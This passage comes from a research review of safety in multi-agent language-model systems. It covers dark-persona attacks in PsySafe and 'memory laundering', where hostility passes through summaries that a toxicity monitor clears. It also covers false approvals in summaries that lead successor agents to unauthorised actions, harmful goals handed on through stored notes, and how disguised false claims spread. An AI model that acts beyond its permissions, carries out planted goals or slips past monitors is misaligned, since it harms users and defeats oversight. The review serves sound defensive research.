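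This shows that fading can lower danger, but over a much longer stretch than PsySafe's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took their first measurement after the start at about round 11, so their experiment doesn't show what happens in rounds one to three. Their characters were also mostly ordinary fictional ones, with no added instruction telling the model to stay in character. When Zhang and colleagues removed that instruction in PsySafe but kept the harmful character, JDR on ordinary tasks in round one dropped from 50.0% to 1.6%, while PDR dropped only from 100% to 85%. One agent still misbehaved on most tasks, but the other almost never joined in. If agents obey this instruction a little less in rounds two and three, JDR could fall a long way.

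Another possibility is that the agents had already finished the task. A planner and an assistant can answer most requests in one round, and may then have little to do except restate the answer or thank each other. In PsySafe's examples from AutoGen, a planner gives the same three steps, nearly word for word, in two different rounds, and agents keep exchanging apologies after refusing. A polite closing message counts as safe, and a single safe message removes the task from JDR. Finishing early would therefore lower joint danger on both kinds of task even if the agents were still just as willing to do harm. This explanation is less plausible for Camel, where the AI user issues a new instruction each round. Camel's JDR fell anyway, although on ordinary tasks the whole fall came between rounds one and two.

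Repeating the attack can't show whether danger falls because the agents have finished the job or because the instruction fades, since each repetition both restates the agents' character and asks them to do the job again. Either the reminder or the new request could have kept joint danger on ordinary tasks above 60% in all three rounds of the repeated combined attack.

New errors can decline for similar reasons in groups without harmful instructions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that new errors in agents' discussions peak in round two, after the agents have read one another's first answers. Later rounds contain fewer new errors, and these are more often failures to correct an earlier mistake. Many groups go wrong after the first exchange and stay wrong. If something similar happened in PsySafe, a quiet third round might mean that the agents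 had accepted the harmful plan and had nothing to add.

Refusals could also have spread from agent to agent, as they did in AutoGen's misleading website case, making later rounds safer as objections built up in the transcript. The researchers' trial of a "police" agent, which criticises dangerous replies, fits this explanation, since joint danger fell further by round three with that agent present. The explanation is close to "self-reflection", but it attributes the fall in danger to one agent's early refusal. The outcome could therefore depend on chance, because a group in which no agent happens to refuse early would carry on behaving dangerously.

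Counting changes between safe and unsafe replies would help a little. *RedDebate* (2025), a framework in which agents debate their answers to harmful prompts, includes an "agreement rate", which measures how often replies change from unsafe to safe between consecutive rounds. It treats each change as the agent recognising its mistake, but it would also count an agent that had forgotten its instructions or finished its job.

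Judge error is the weakest of the rival explanations, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The human evaluator's JDR on dangerous tasks fell about as far as the judge's, and on ordinary tasks the human's count fell by four tasks and the judge's by three. The judge reads each reply alone, so it could miss more danger as the conversation goes on if later replies depend more on what came before. The human check addresses this problem only if the evaluator read the replies in context. It also covered only GPT-3.5 Turbo under one attack, so nobody checked the labels for Vicuna-13b or Gemini Pro, which had the most surprising results.

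One experiment could decide between most of these explanations. A researcher would freeze a transcript after round one and make several copies. One copy would keep the dangerous messages, another would replace them with harmless messages of the same length, and a third would have any refusals removed. The agents would continue from each copy under the same instructions. If danger fell as much in the harmless copy as in the original, accumulated harm could not be the cause of the fall.

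### Have newer models shown the same fall?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published rerun of PsySafe on models from 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe their data and code as public, although according to a version of the project's page, they were still organising the code. Several later experiments are relevant, but each differs from PsySafe in an important way.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations* (2025) comes closest to a second observation of the fall in danger. It follows one simulated group of agents for 600 steps. The agents plan rooftop races, talk about them and store them in memory. At step 100 an agent keeps the plan because it suits the group's aim of having fun, but the agents later revise it. GPT-4o and Claude improved earlier in the simulation than a small Qwen model. However, a separate judge agent kept evaluating the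 plans and prompting revisions, so the improvement doesn't show that agents become safer without correction.

Conversations with a persistent human-style opponent show the opposite trend. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user keeps pressing an assistant that at first refuses harmful requests, with some conversations reaching 101 messages. Every model tested became more likely to comply, even though the user's messages generally became safer. The researchers suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely, which is nearly the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' account of how accumulated harm works.

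The starting points probably explain much of this disagreement. Danger has a lot of room to fall in PsySafe, where the agents begin under a full-strength attack and joint danger is already high, and a lot of room to rise in the long conversations, where the assistant begins by refusing. How openly the harm appears may also matter. PsySafe's dangerous tasks give the whole request in the first message, where a model is most likely to notice the harm. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares this with spreading a harmful aim over several turns, and the spread-out version led to much more harmful replies in all three models tested.

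*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated workplaces. One agent did the work, and the researchers controlled three influences on it: its supervisor, its fellow agents and its long-term memory. Each could encourage safe behaviour, encourage unsafe behaviour or stay neutral. With no unsafe influence, the agent disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases. The rate was 60.1% with two unsafe influences and 50.3% with all three. Five of the six models had a lower rate with three than with two.

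That resembles PsySafe's repeated attack on dangerous tasks, where adding hostile material made agents behave better. But the rate with three bad influences is still three times the rate with none, so the resemblance is limited. Luo and colleagues suggest that an extra bad influence adds little pressure once the others dominate, and may conflict with them, but they don't establish the mechanism. They also don't report danger by round, so their results can't show a decline over time.

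When the agent's memory was hostile, adding a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues raised the rate of unsafe behaviour by 14.5 percentage points overall, and the rate rose in all six models. This is evidence against the idea that objections calm a group down.

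## How does harmful text in memory affect the next agent?

Wang and colleagues find that hostile text in memory makes the next agents more hostile. The effect is large when agents read the original messages. It seems to be much smaller when they read only a summary, though the published figures differ on how small. Because Wang and colleagues corrupt one agent and measure the others, they can separate the effect of the record from the effect of the agents' own corrupted instructions. PsySafe can't, because Zhang and colleagues never gave the same agents a harmful record and a harmless one.

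### The forum experiment

Each simulated discussion starts with a real post from the Reddit forum r/politics. Wang and colleagues left out posts that already scored as toxic, so that later hostility would have to come from the seeded agent, which writes the first reply. Only that agent's instructions differ within a pair of runs. The other agents are told to act as engaged users.

In the simplest layout, the discussion is a chain of four replies, one from the seeded agent followed by three ordinary ones. Suppose the seeded agent insults the person who wrote the post. The next agent reads the insult, or a summary of it, and replies. The agent after that reads a record shaped by both the insult and the first reaction to it.

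The researchers did this for 200 opening posts, each in a hostile and a constructive version. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the replies and summaries in the main experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote them in others. A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of every reply and summary on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues treat 0.5 as the alarm level, so a monitor using it would pass any text that scores lower.

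### Two measures of influence

The mean downstream shift is the paired difference $\Delta\mu(s)$, which leaves out the seeded agent's own messages, averaged over the 200 opening posts:

$$\overline{\Delta\mu} = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{s}\Delta\mu(s).$$

A shift of 0.2 means that the ordinary agents' replies scored 0.2 higher on average when the seeded agent was hostile.

The sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG) covers only the replies that followed a clean-looking summary. If $M_t$ is the summary an agent read, $v_{t+1}$ the reply it then wrote, $\text{tox}$ the Detoxify score of a text, and $\tau$ the alarm level, then

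$$\text{SPG}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{toxic}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{tox}(v_{t+1}) \mid \text{tox}(M_t)<\tau,\ \text{neutral}\big].$$

For example, if 90 of 100 summaries from the hostile runs score below the alarm level, the SPG compares the replies that followed those 90 with those that followed clean summaries in the constructive runs. It excludes the replies that followed the other ten. A positive SPG means that a monitor could approve every summary in the comparison and still miss a difference in how the agents behave.

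### Clean summaries, hostile replies

In the main test of summaries, each agent received a running summary and the message it was answering. Summaries from the hostile runs had an average toxicity of 0.085, against 0.0007 in the constructive runs, and all scored below 0.5. But the agents' replies averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive runs, an SPG of 0.140. Wang and colleagues call this "memory laundering" because the summary looks clean but the hostility still affects later replies.

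Most agents did not pick up the hostility, but some picked it up completely. At least one reply in twenty in the hostile runs scored 0.93 or more, although the average was 0.141. If every reply scored either 0.95 or zero, that average would mean that about 15% of replies were hostile and the rest were harmless.

Compared discussion by discussion, the runs differ by an average of 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.226), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the summary may not have caused it, because the first ordinary agent also read the hostile message directly and could have been responding to that message with an insult of its own.

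How well the summaries hide the hostility also depends on the alarm level. Their average score is about 120 times higher in the hostile runs, so a monitor that compared summaries with a normal baseline might notice hostility that the 0.5 alarm misses. Wang and colleagues disagree, reporting that at least 99% of summaries score below 0.03. These figures can't all describe the same summaries. If 99% score below 0.03 and none reaches 0.5, the average for the hostile runs can be at most about 0.04, which is about half the reported 0.085. This inconsistency doesn't affect the claim that summaries pass at 0.5, but it casts doubt on the claim that they would pass at any sensible level.

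### Transcript against summary

To separate the routes, Wang and colleagues varied what the ordinary agents could read in the four-reply chain. The table's last column shows the average toxicity of the final reply in the hostile runs.

| What each agent read | Mean downstream shift | SPG | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – | 0.143 |
| Previous message only | 0.166 | – | 0.017 |
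| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Summary and previous message | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 |

The full transcript had the largest effect. Every later agent could see the seeded agent's exact words, and their replies became much more toxic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports something similar for single replies. Agents that simulated particular social media users wrote few toxic replies without examples of the user's comments, but toxicity emerged when the prompt included them. Those agents were supposed to resemble the user, so copying was partly their task, whereas Wang's ordinary agents had no such reason to copy.

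The summary alone had a mean shift of only 0.012, less than a twentieth of the transcript's. Wang and colleagues emphasise its SPG of 0.097 and conclude that transcripts carry open hostility while summaries carry a hidden influence. But all the summaries in this condition were clean, so the SPG's filter removed nothing, and the two measures should be equal if they covered the same replies. The SPG is about eight times the mean shift, and the researchers don't explain why.

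The 95th percentile of reply toxicity in the same condition adds to the doubt. It is 0.678, so at least 5% of replies scored that high, and those replies alone would bring the average to 0.034. That is nearly three times the reported shift, and the constructive runs elsewhere score far too close to zero to explain the difference. Either the measures cover different sets of replies or one of the figures is wrong. Based on the published figures, the influence of a summary alone could be barely detectable or more than half as strong as the headline result.

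The final replies are better evidence that summaries matter. When agents read only the previous message, hostility had almost disappeared by the last reply (0.017). Adding the summary left the mean shift practically unchanged (0.166 and 0.168) but raised hostility in the final reply to 0.147, about the same as with the full transcript. A likely reason is that when agents see only the previous message, each reaction can be milder than the last, whereas agents that also see the summary still read that there was a fight. So the summary's main effect in this experiment may have been to make hostility last longer. Wang and colleagues don't stress this comparison, and they report no margins of error for it.

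Toxicity did not climb from reply to reply in the transcript runs. The final reply scored 0.143, well below the average of about 0.27 for all the ordinary replies, so the earlier ones must have been more toxic on average. Three ordinary replies are too few to tell whether the toxicity would have disappeared or settled at a lower level.

### Why summarising removes insults and keeps the conflict

Insults tend to drop out of the summaries while the anger stays, largely because the summariser's instructions ask for a short text that keeps the key points and tone. An insult is rarely a key point, but the fact that people are angry with one another is both a key point and part of the tone.

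Wang and colleagues give a typical summary: "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". The sentence contains no abuse, and Detoxify would probably not flag it. But an agent asked to join the discussion may continue the pattern and write a heated reply. In other examples, the summary removes abusive words but keeps a division between "us" and "them", and the next agent takes a side.

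Detoxify scores the wording of the summary, while the agent uses the summary to work out what kind of conversation it is in. A summary can describe hostility politely, so it can get a low toxicity score and still lead the agent to treat the conversation as hostile. This is also why Wang and colleagues recommend cleaning messages before the software summarises them.

The experiment doesn't establish which part of a summary affects the next agent. The agent might react to being told that the discussion is heated, or to a one-sided account of the argument. The summariser's instruction to keep the tone may also matter, because the tone is what spreads. A summariser that recorded only claims and decisions might produce a much smaller effect, or it might keep the one-sided account and produce the same effect.

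The choice of model matters too. With no defences, Llama 3.1 8B had a mean shift of 0.130, not far below GPT-4o mini's 0.168, but its SPG was only 0.015, about a tenth of GPT-4o mini's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama being more likely to refuse when the context is hostile. That explanation doesn't fit the mean shift well, since a model that resisted hostile context should also have shown less open hostility. The Llama agents also had a full view of the thread, so the two set-ups may not be comparable.

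### Branching conversations

The effect was weaker when the simulated threads branched, as real forum threads do. The researchers repeated the summary test on a tree in which each message gets three replies, up to three levels deep, for 40 messages in total. The SPG fell from 0.140 to 0.049 and the mean shift from 0.168 to 0.039. Both were still positive, but the final reply in the hostile runs scored below 0.01.

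Two suggested reasons for the drop in larger discussions are that each agent reads the hostile framing alongside other contributions, and that the summariser has to compress more when there are many participants. A third reason is that one hostile reply makes up a smaller share of 40 messages than of four.

The layout also mattered when agents could read everything. The table compares discussions where the seeded agent was hostile once with those where it was hostile several times.

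| Layout, full transcript visible | Mean shift, one hostile reply | Mean shift, several hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | – |
| Tree | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide, shallow tree | 0.025 | 0.060 |

The intervals are wide (0.013 to 0.220 for the tree with one hostile reply), so the order of the layouts is uncertain. But increasing the number of hostile messages made the other agents two to five times as hostile in all three layouts where this was tested. In PsySafe, on dangerous tasks, danger fell faster when more attack text was inserted into the transcript.

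### From simulated threads to live forums

Four replies on a political topic are a narrow test. The agents have no tools, lasting memory or task to complete, and GPT-4o mini is several generations old. The test also measured only toxicity, and only with Detoxify, so the results provide little evidence about fraud, data leaks or sabotage.

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents. Negative posts attracted many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but the replies mostly turned neutral, and there was little sign that negative sentiment spread from one day to the next. This seems to be some evidence against the idea that hostility spreads by being read.

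*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) studied about 148,000 agents on the same network and found more mixed results. Individual agents tended to disengage from hostile content, but threads that began with conflict were more likely to contain conflict later. Neither study has paired runs, so a thread might stay hostile because its topic is divisive rather than because agents read the earlier hostile posts.

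Hostility also has few chances to spread far on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found that two-thirds of posts received no comments and that replies to replies occurred in only 0.5% of cases. Wang's chain forces each agent to answer the previous one, which agents on Moltbook rarely do. Agents working on a joint task are probably more like Wang's chain, since each has to read what the others did before it can continue.

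### Summaries that change what agents do

For agents with tools, an inaccurate sentence about permissions can do more damage than a hostile one. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested this with agents that keep records, write reports and edit code. During each task, the agent writes a summary, the software deletes the history, and a fresh copy of the agent (the successor) continues from the summary alone. A separate list of permissions, which the agent doesn't control, sets what it may actually do.

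Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, sometimes wrote approvals or restrictions that didn't exist. In one set of runs, 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a false approval, and 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively, contained a false restriction. A case counted only if two AI readers agreed on it. Human readers who checked a sample marked more cases than the AI readers did, so the true rates may be higher.

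Chu then restored the task to the moment of the summary and ran the successor again with each false sentence replaced by neutral filler. This is a more direct test than Wang's because the rest of the summary stays the same. Replacing false approvals cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu pooled the first result after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Individual cases are noisy. In one, the summary mentioned an approval that the approver had already withdrawn. The successor made the change in two of four runs with the original sentence, in none with the filler, and in all four when Chu replaced a different sentence.

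The planned test, on false restrictions, found almost no effect. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference easily explained by chance. In one example, the successor kept asking after Chu removed the false restriction and stopped only when the summary stated that no approval was necessary. The rest of a summary can evidently support the same conclusion as the deleted sentence, so deleting individual sentences is an unreliable way to clean up a summary.

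Summaries can also cause harm by leaving things out. *Governance Decay* (2026) studies rules that exist only in an agent's conversation, such as a company's policy on what the agent may do. When a language model summarised the history, agents broke the rules in 26% of cases. They never broke them under a method that keeps the oldest part of the conversation, which contained the policy. The rate depended much more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it, so a careful agent can break a rule because a different model left it out. Violations rose from 0% with no summarising to 78% after four rounds. Unlike in Wang's experiment, there is no hostile or harmful text to detect.

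Notes that overstate a user's claim also have a measurable effect. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called PASB, in which agents relied less on such claims in later sessions after the experimenters edited the notes.

### Does neutral wording get harm past refusals?

Zhang and colleagues think that dangerous text in memory eventually triggers refusals, while Wang and colleagues find that hostile text leads to more hostility. Both may be right if agents refuse harm when they can recognise it, and a summary can remove the words that make it recognisable. For example, if a summary left out the invented buyers, the kettle team's reviewer would find nothing to object to.

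This explanation is an inference from two very different experiments, and Wang's results fit it only partly. The agents that read the insults in full were the most hostile, but they should have been the best behaved if open harm led to refusal. This is probably because GPT-4o mini's developers didn't train it to refuse to write rude replies in political arguments, whereas PsySafe's dangerous tasks are requests for help with malware and fraud. The explanation can apply only to harm that a model would refuse if somebody asked for it openly.

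*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, and it uses recent models. One agent is given a harmful goal that it can't yet carry out and can write notes to a persistent memory. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then starts with those notes in its context. A run counts only if the first agent writes down the goal and the second carries it out. Half of the 20 scenarios involve obviously harmful actions, such as leaking confidential information. The others involve actions that are wrong only in context, such as softening an email that the user asked the assistant to send word for word.

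When the first agent had an explicit goal, the second carried it out in 48% of runs for the openly harmful scenarios and 68% for the subtler ones, across ten models. An automatic auditor that read each note before the software stored it reduced these rates to 14% and 40%. Das and colleagues explain that the auditor reduced the rate less in the subtler scenarios because notes about openly harmful goals often state the harm, while the others can look like ordinary policies or lessons learned.

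Later agents sometimes recognised openly harmful text without an auditor. In a follow-up with ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues let other agents work with the same memory before testing whether the goal still had an effect. The effect faded in the three scenarios with the highest harm ratings. In two of these, an agent flagged the note as hostile or planted. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues describe, but there were only a few cases.

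The figures support the idea that obvious harm is easier to catch, but recognition is still unreliable, since agents with ordinary instructions carried out openly harmful goals in almost half of the runs. Agents can also fail to refuse a harmful goal because of how they receive it, even when the wording stays the same. Wu and colleagues found 5 to 45 percentage points more harm when agents inherited a harmful job in progress than when they received the same goal as a direct request.

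Das and colleagues' comparison has another weakness here, because the openly harmful and subtler scenarios differ in their goals as well as their wording. The first agent may also have been more reluctant to write down an openly harmful goal, which would lower the rate before the second agent had read anything. To test the reconciliation properly, a researcher would need to store the same harmful plan in blunt and in neutral words and give each version to the same agent at the same point in a task. Chu's replay method could do this with very little change.

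## When does one agent's error spread to the whole group?

An error spreads through a group when agents pass it on faster than they drop it. Wang and colleagues' four-reply chains are too short to show whether an error takes over a group or dies out. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this spread with equations from epidemiology and by planting single errors in six agent frameworks.

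They follow one false claim at a time. Suppose the kettle team's planner wrongly writes that the shop's customer list has moved to a new web address. The coder adopts the claim if it repeats the new address or writes a program that depends on it, but not if it mentions the address only to reject it.

### The equation for one round

For each agent $i$, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that it has adopted the claim at round $t$. The pass-on chance $\beta$ is the probability that one agent's output, if it contains the error, leads a given reader to adopt it in the next round. The loss rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the claim by the next round, because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks another source. If $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, then

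$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

The term $(1-\delta)s_i(t)$ is the probability that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The rest is the probability that it had not adopted the claim and now takes it from at least one of the agents it reads. The product is the probability that none of those agents' outputs passes the claim on. Xie and colleagues call the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents the coverage, $S(t)$, which corresponds to the share of dangerous messages in the earlier example with ten tasks.

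Take three agents who all read each other, with $\beta=0.2$ and every adoption probability at 0.05. Each agent reads two others, so the chance of picking up the error from at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.2\times 0.05)^2 = 1-0.99^2 = 0.0199.$$

Only an agent that hasn't yet adopted the error can pick it up, so the probability that an agent newly adopts it is $0.95\times 0.0199 \approx 0.019$. If $\delta=0.1$, the probability that an agent already has the error and keeps it is $0.9\times 0.05=0.045$, which brings the new adoption probability to about 0.064. If $\delta=0.5$, the probability of having and keeping the error is 0.025, and the new adoption probability is about 0.044.

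Agents in both groups are equally likely to pass the error on, but it grows only in the group with $\delta=0.1$. Repeating the calculation for that group gives 16% after five rounds and 39% after ten, and the value eventually levels off at about 73%. With $\delta=0.5$, it falls towards zero.

The equation treats each output that an agent reads as an independent attempt to pass the error on. If the coder and the reviewer both repeat the planner's wrong address, a fourth agent gets three chances to adopt it, even though only the planner made the mistake. Agents may actually behave this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that a repeated or paraphrased claim can look like agreement between independent sources when nobody has added any evidence.

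### The condition for early growth

While few agents have the error, Xie and colleagues simplify the equation and find that coverage eventually changes by a factor of about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. The error therefore grows if

$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta.$$

$A$ is a table of ones and zeros that records who reads whom, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the group. Suppose every agent starts with a score of 1, and at each step its new score is the sum of the scores of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the scores grow per step in the long run.

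With three agents who all read each other, the scores go from 1 to 2 to 4, so the spectral radius is 2. For $\beta=0.2$, the error therefore grows when $\delta<0.4$, which is why it grew at $\delta=0.1$ and shrank at $\delta=0.5$. With five agents who all read each other, the spectral radius is 4. In a five-agent star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with four others that don't read each other. The scores then quadruple every two steps, so the spectral radius is 2.

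In a one-way chain of five agents, each agent reads only the one before it. The first agent reads nobody, so its score becomes zero after one step. The next agent's score becomes zero a step later, and after five steps all five scores are zero. The spectral radius is zero, so the condition cannot hold, however large $\beta$ is.

### Fitted values for four structures

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by running groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per structure. The values of $\rho(A)$ below follow from their definitions of the structures.

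| Structure | β | δ | ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on a random draw | 0.82 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.98 |

The estimated loss rates are tiny, so errors that entered these groups almost never left. For the group in which everyone reads everyone, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.48, about 60 times the loss rate. The condition would predict that the error dies out in this group only if the pass-on chance fell below about 0.006.

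But the near-zero loss rates are partly a result of the method. These experiments used a random, meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact codeword. An agent has no reason to check or reject a meaningless codeword, so a low loss rate is unsurprising. Xie and colleagues also treated any run that reached full coverage early as fully covered for all remaining rounds, so any later loss in those runs could not appear in the data.

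The pass-on chance $\beta$ also seems to depend on the structure, although Xie and colleagues intended it to measure how susceptible the agents are, regardless of who reads whom. It is highest in the chain, where each agent has one source, and lowest where each agent has four. Perhaps each message influences an agent less when the agent reads several, as seemed to happen in Wang and colleagues' branching threads. If so, adding connections raises $\rho(A)$ but lowers $\beta$, and a developer can't use one structure's $\beta$ to predict what happens in another.

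### How the error got through a one-way chain

Each agent in the table's chain links only to the next, so the chain's spectral radius is zero. Since $\beta\rho(A)=0$ is less than $\delta=0.005$, the condition predicts no growth, but coverage reached 92%. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and they report the difference between $\beta\rho(A)$ and $\delta$ only for stars and for groups in which all agents read each other.

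The full equation works well for the chain. If the first agent certainly has the error and the other four don't, four rounds with $\beta=0.92$ and $\delta=0.005$ give a coverage of 93%, very close to the reported figure. The shortcut condition is misleading here because it tests whether an error can sustain itself through loops, and a one-way chain has none. Given unlimited rounds, each agent would eventually drop the error, and nobody would pass it back to the start. At a loss rate of 0.005, however, an agent keeps the error for 200 rounds on average, and the error reaches the end of the chain in only four hand-overs.

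Many real pipelines pass work in one direction only. The spectral radius of any such pipeline is zero, even if later agents can read everything that earlier ones wrote. A developer who relied on the spectral radius condition would wrongly conclude that errors cannot spread in these systems.

The condition can also hold when an error spreads very little. When Xie and colleagues placed a filter between the agents of a star, $\beta\rho(A)$ still exceeded $\delta$ by 0.07, but final coverage was only 4%, because growth of 7% per round is slow and the run ended before the error could spread far. So in groups with loops, the condition indicates whether an error will grow or shrink, but not how far it will spread in a limited number of rounds. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio of the two sides as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

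### One false notice in six frameworks

For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the first agent to work, then counted how many of the three or four agents in each group adopted it. They ran the test on AutoGen, Camel and MetaGPT, which also appeared in PsySafe, and on LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI.

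Coverage reached 100% in five of the six frameworks. In LangChain, where agents work in a chain, it averaged 89.2%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. Some groups included a reviewer agent, but this didn't reliably stop the notice. A reviewer that reads only what the other agents wrote may be unable to spot a wrong address once they have all adopted it, because nothing in the record contradicts it.

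The notice spread step by step when agents were connected in a chain, and abruptly in a star once the hub agent had adopted it. When all agents read a shared conversation, the spread took at most three messages.

The notice could spread more easily than an ordinary mistake because it was part of an agent's standing instructions. In a separate attack experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a single message and checked whether the finished work contained it. They used 20 tasks of each of three kinds and ran each task three times per condition. When they stated the claim plainly, the rate at which it reached the finished work was near zero in all but one case, MetaGPT on multi-step maths problems, where it was 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security measure, it usually appeared in the finished work.

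| Framework | Structure | Coverage, notice in instructions | Finished work corrupted, disguised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 94.4% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 42.2% |
| AutoGen | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 98.6% |
| Camel | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 99.7% |

The contrast between plain and disguised claims suggests that how believable an error looks matters at least as much as the group's structure. The difference between LangGraph and CrewAI, which both have a star structure, suggests the same about details of the software. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to the logs of these attacks, $\beta$ was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI. The fits were much looser than for the codeword, with a typical error in coverage of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points.

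The loss rate also varied between sets of runs. In the attack logs, it was 0.000 for LangGraph and 0.002 for AutoGen, but in another set of runs on the same two frameworks, also without a filter, it was 0.08 and 0.10.

Where the error starts can matter more than any of these factors. In the two star frameworks, the notice reached every agent when it began with the hub. When it began with a worker, coverage was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One worker is already 25% of a group of four, so the worker with the notice must often not have repeated it or not have had a turn, since LangGraph's hub chooses which worker acts next.

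The equation explains the direction of this difference but not its size. With the $\beta$ of 0.47 and zero loss rate fitted to LangGraph, it predicts that an error starting with one worker will reach about 71% coverage after three rounds, because the worker would pass it to the hub and the hub would pass it to everyone. The real hub seems to have taken in much less from its workers than they took in from it, which the equation can't represent because it uses a single pass-on chance for all links. In the kettle team, a mistake by whichever agent coordinates the others is therefore likely to be far more dangerous than the same mistake by the reviewer.

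### Does the same hold for harmful conduct?

Xie and colleagues track false claims, so applying their results to harmful conduct is an inference. An agent that repeats an outdated notice makes an honest mistake, but one that continues a fraud has to do something its developers probably trained it to refuse.

In the equation, refusals would raise the loss rate $\delta$ and lower the pass-on chance, and even a moderate change could reverse the outcome. In the worked example, the error dies out once $\delta$ exceeds 0.4. But refusals don't fit the equation very well. It uses the same $\delta$ in every round, whereas Zhang and colleagues think agents refuse more as harmful text builds up. If so, harm could spread at first and then retreat, which a fixed loss rate can't produce. The equation also treats an agent that has just rejected the error as no less likely than any other to adopt it in the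 next round. Nor does it let an agent's objection affect the agents that read it, as the reviewer's objection did in the kettle team.

Joint danger in PsySafe mostly fell from round to round, whereas the false notice spread until nearly every agent had it. Only Vicuna-13b's danger rates clearly rose, as they would if an error were spreading.

Das and colleagues' experiment with harmful goals in stored notes comes closest to measuring $\beta$ for harmful conduct. The second agent carried out the goal often enough for harm to spread in a group whose agents rarely drop such goals. However, the rates come from a single hand-over and include the chance that the first agent writes the goal down. Das and colleagues also didn't measure how quickly agents abandon such goals, so nobody can check the growth condition for harmful conduct.

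### Contamination along a four-stage pipeline

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the forum experiment) reports an experiment in which four agents passed work in sequence from planner to executor to specialist to validator. All four used GPT-4o mini but had different instructions and separate working contexts. In each run, only the planner received contaminating content, such as a false fact or an order to recommend a certain programming language. A language model then judged which agents' outputs showed that content.

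Without any protection, the planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47 and the specialist's in 72. The validator, which came last and whose job was to check the work, produced contaminated output in 75. Wang describes the increase from planner to validator as an amplification of 1.9 times.

Xie and colleagues' equation can't produce this rise. In a single pass down a chain, an agent can pick up an error only from the agents before it, so contamination can't be more common at one stage than at the one before. At least one agent was contaminated in 78 runs. In 38 of them, the planner's output looked clean and the contamination became visible only later, which explains the rise. In 39 of the other 40, all four agents were contaminated.

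The planner had received the contaminating content in those runs too, and apparently passed it on without showing any effect in its own output. It could have done so through messages, the results of tool calls or a list of tools that the agents shared. The planner may also not have had to choose a language, and an instruction to recommend a certain one has little effect until an agent has to choose. Checking only the first agent's output would have missed nearly half of the runs that went wrong.

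The 100 runs consist of five scenarios with 20 runs each, and the model's settings removed most of its randomness, so they aren't 100 independent cases. If two scenarios always contaminated the planner, they alone would account for 40 runs. The rise from 40 to 75 may therefore depend heavily on which five scenarios Wang chose.

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that no single loss rate applies to all errors. In these tests, conversations continued on unrelated topics for 20 turns after the contamination. An implanted preference was still there at the end in all three models tested, GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models. GPT-4o mini never adopted an implanted false fact, but the Qwen models ignored it at first, then adopted it and kept it. The Qwen models never adopted implanted instructions, while GPT-4o mini did after a delay. An implanted style of speaking disappeared from both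 Qwen models but not from GPT-4o mini. Each result comes from five runs, which usually all agreed.

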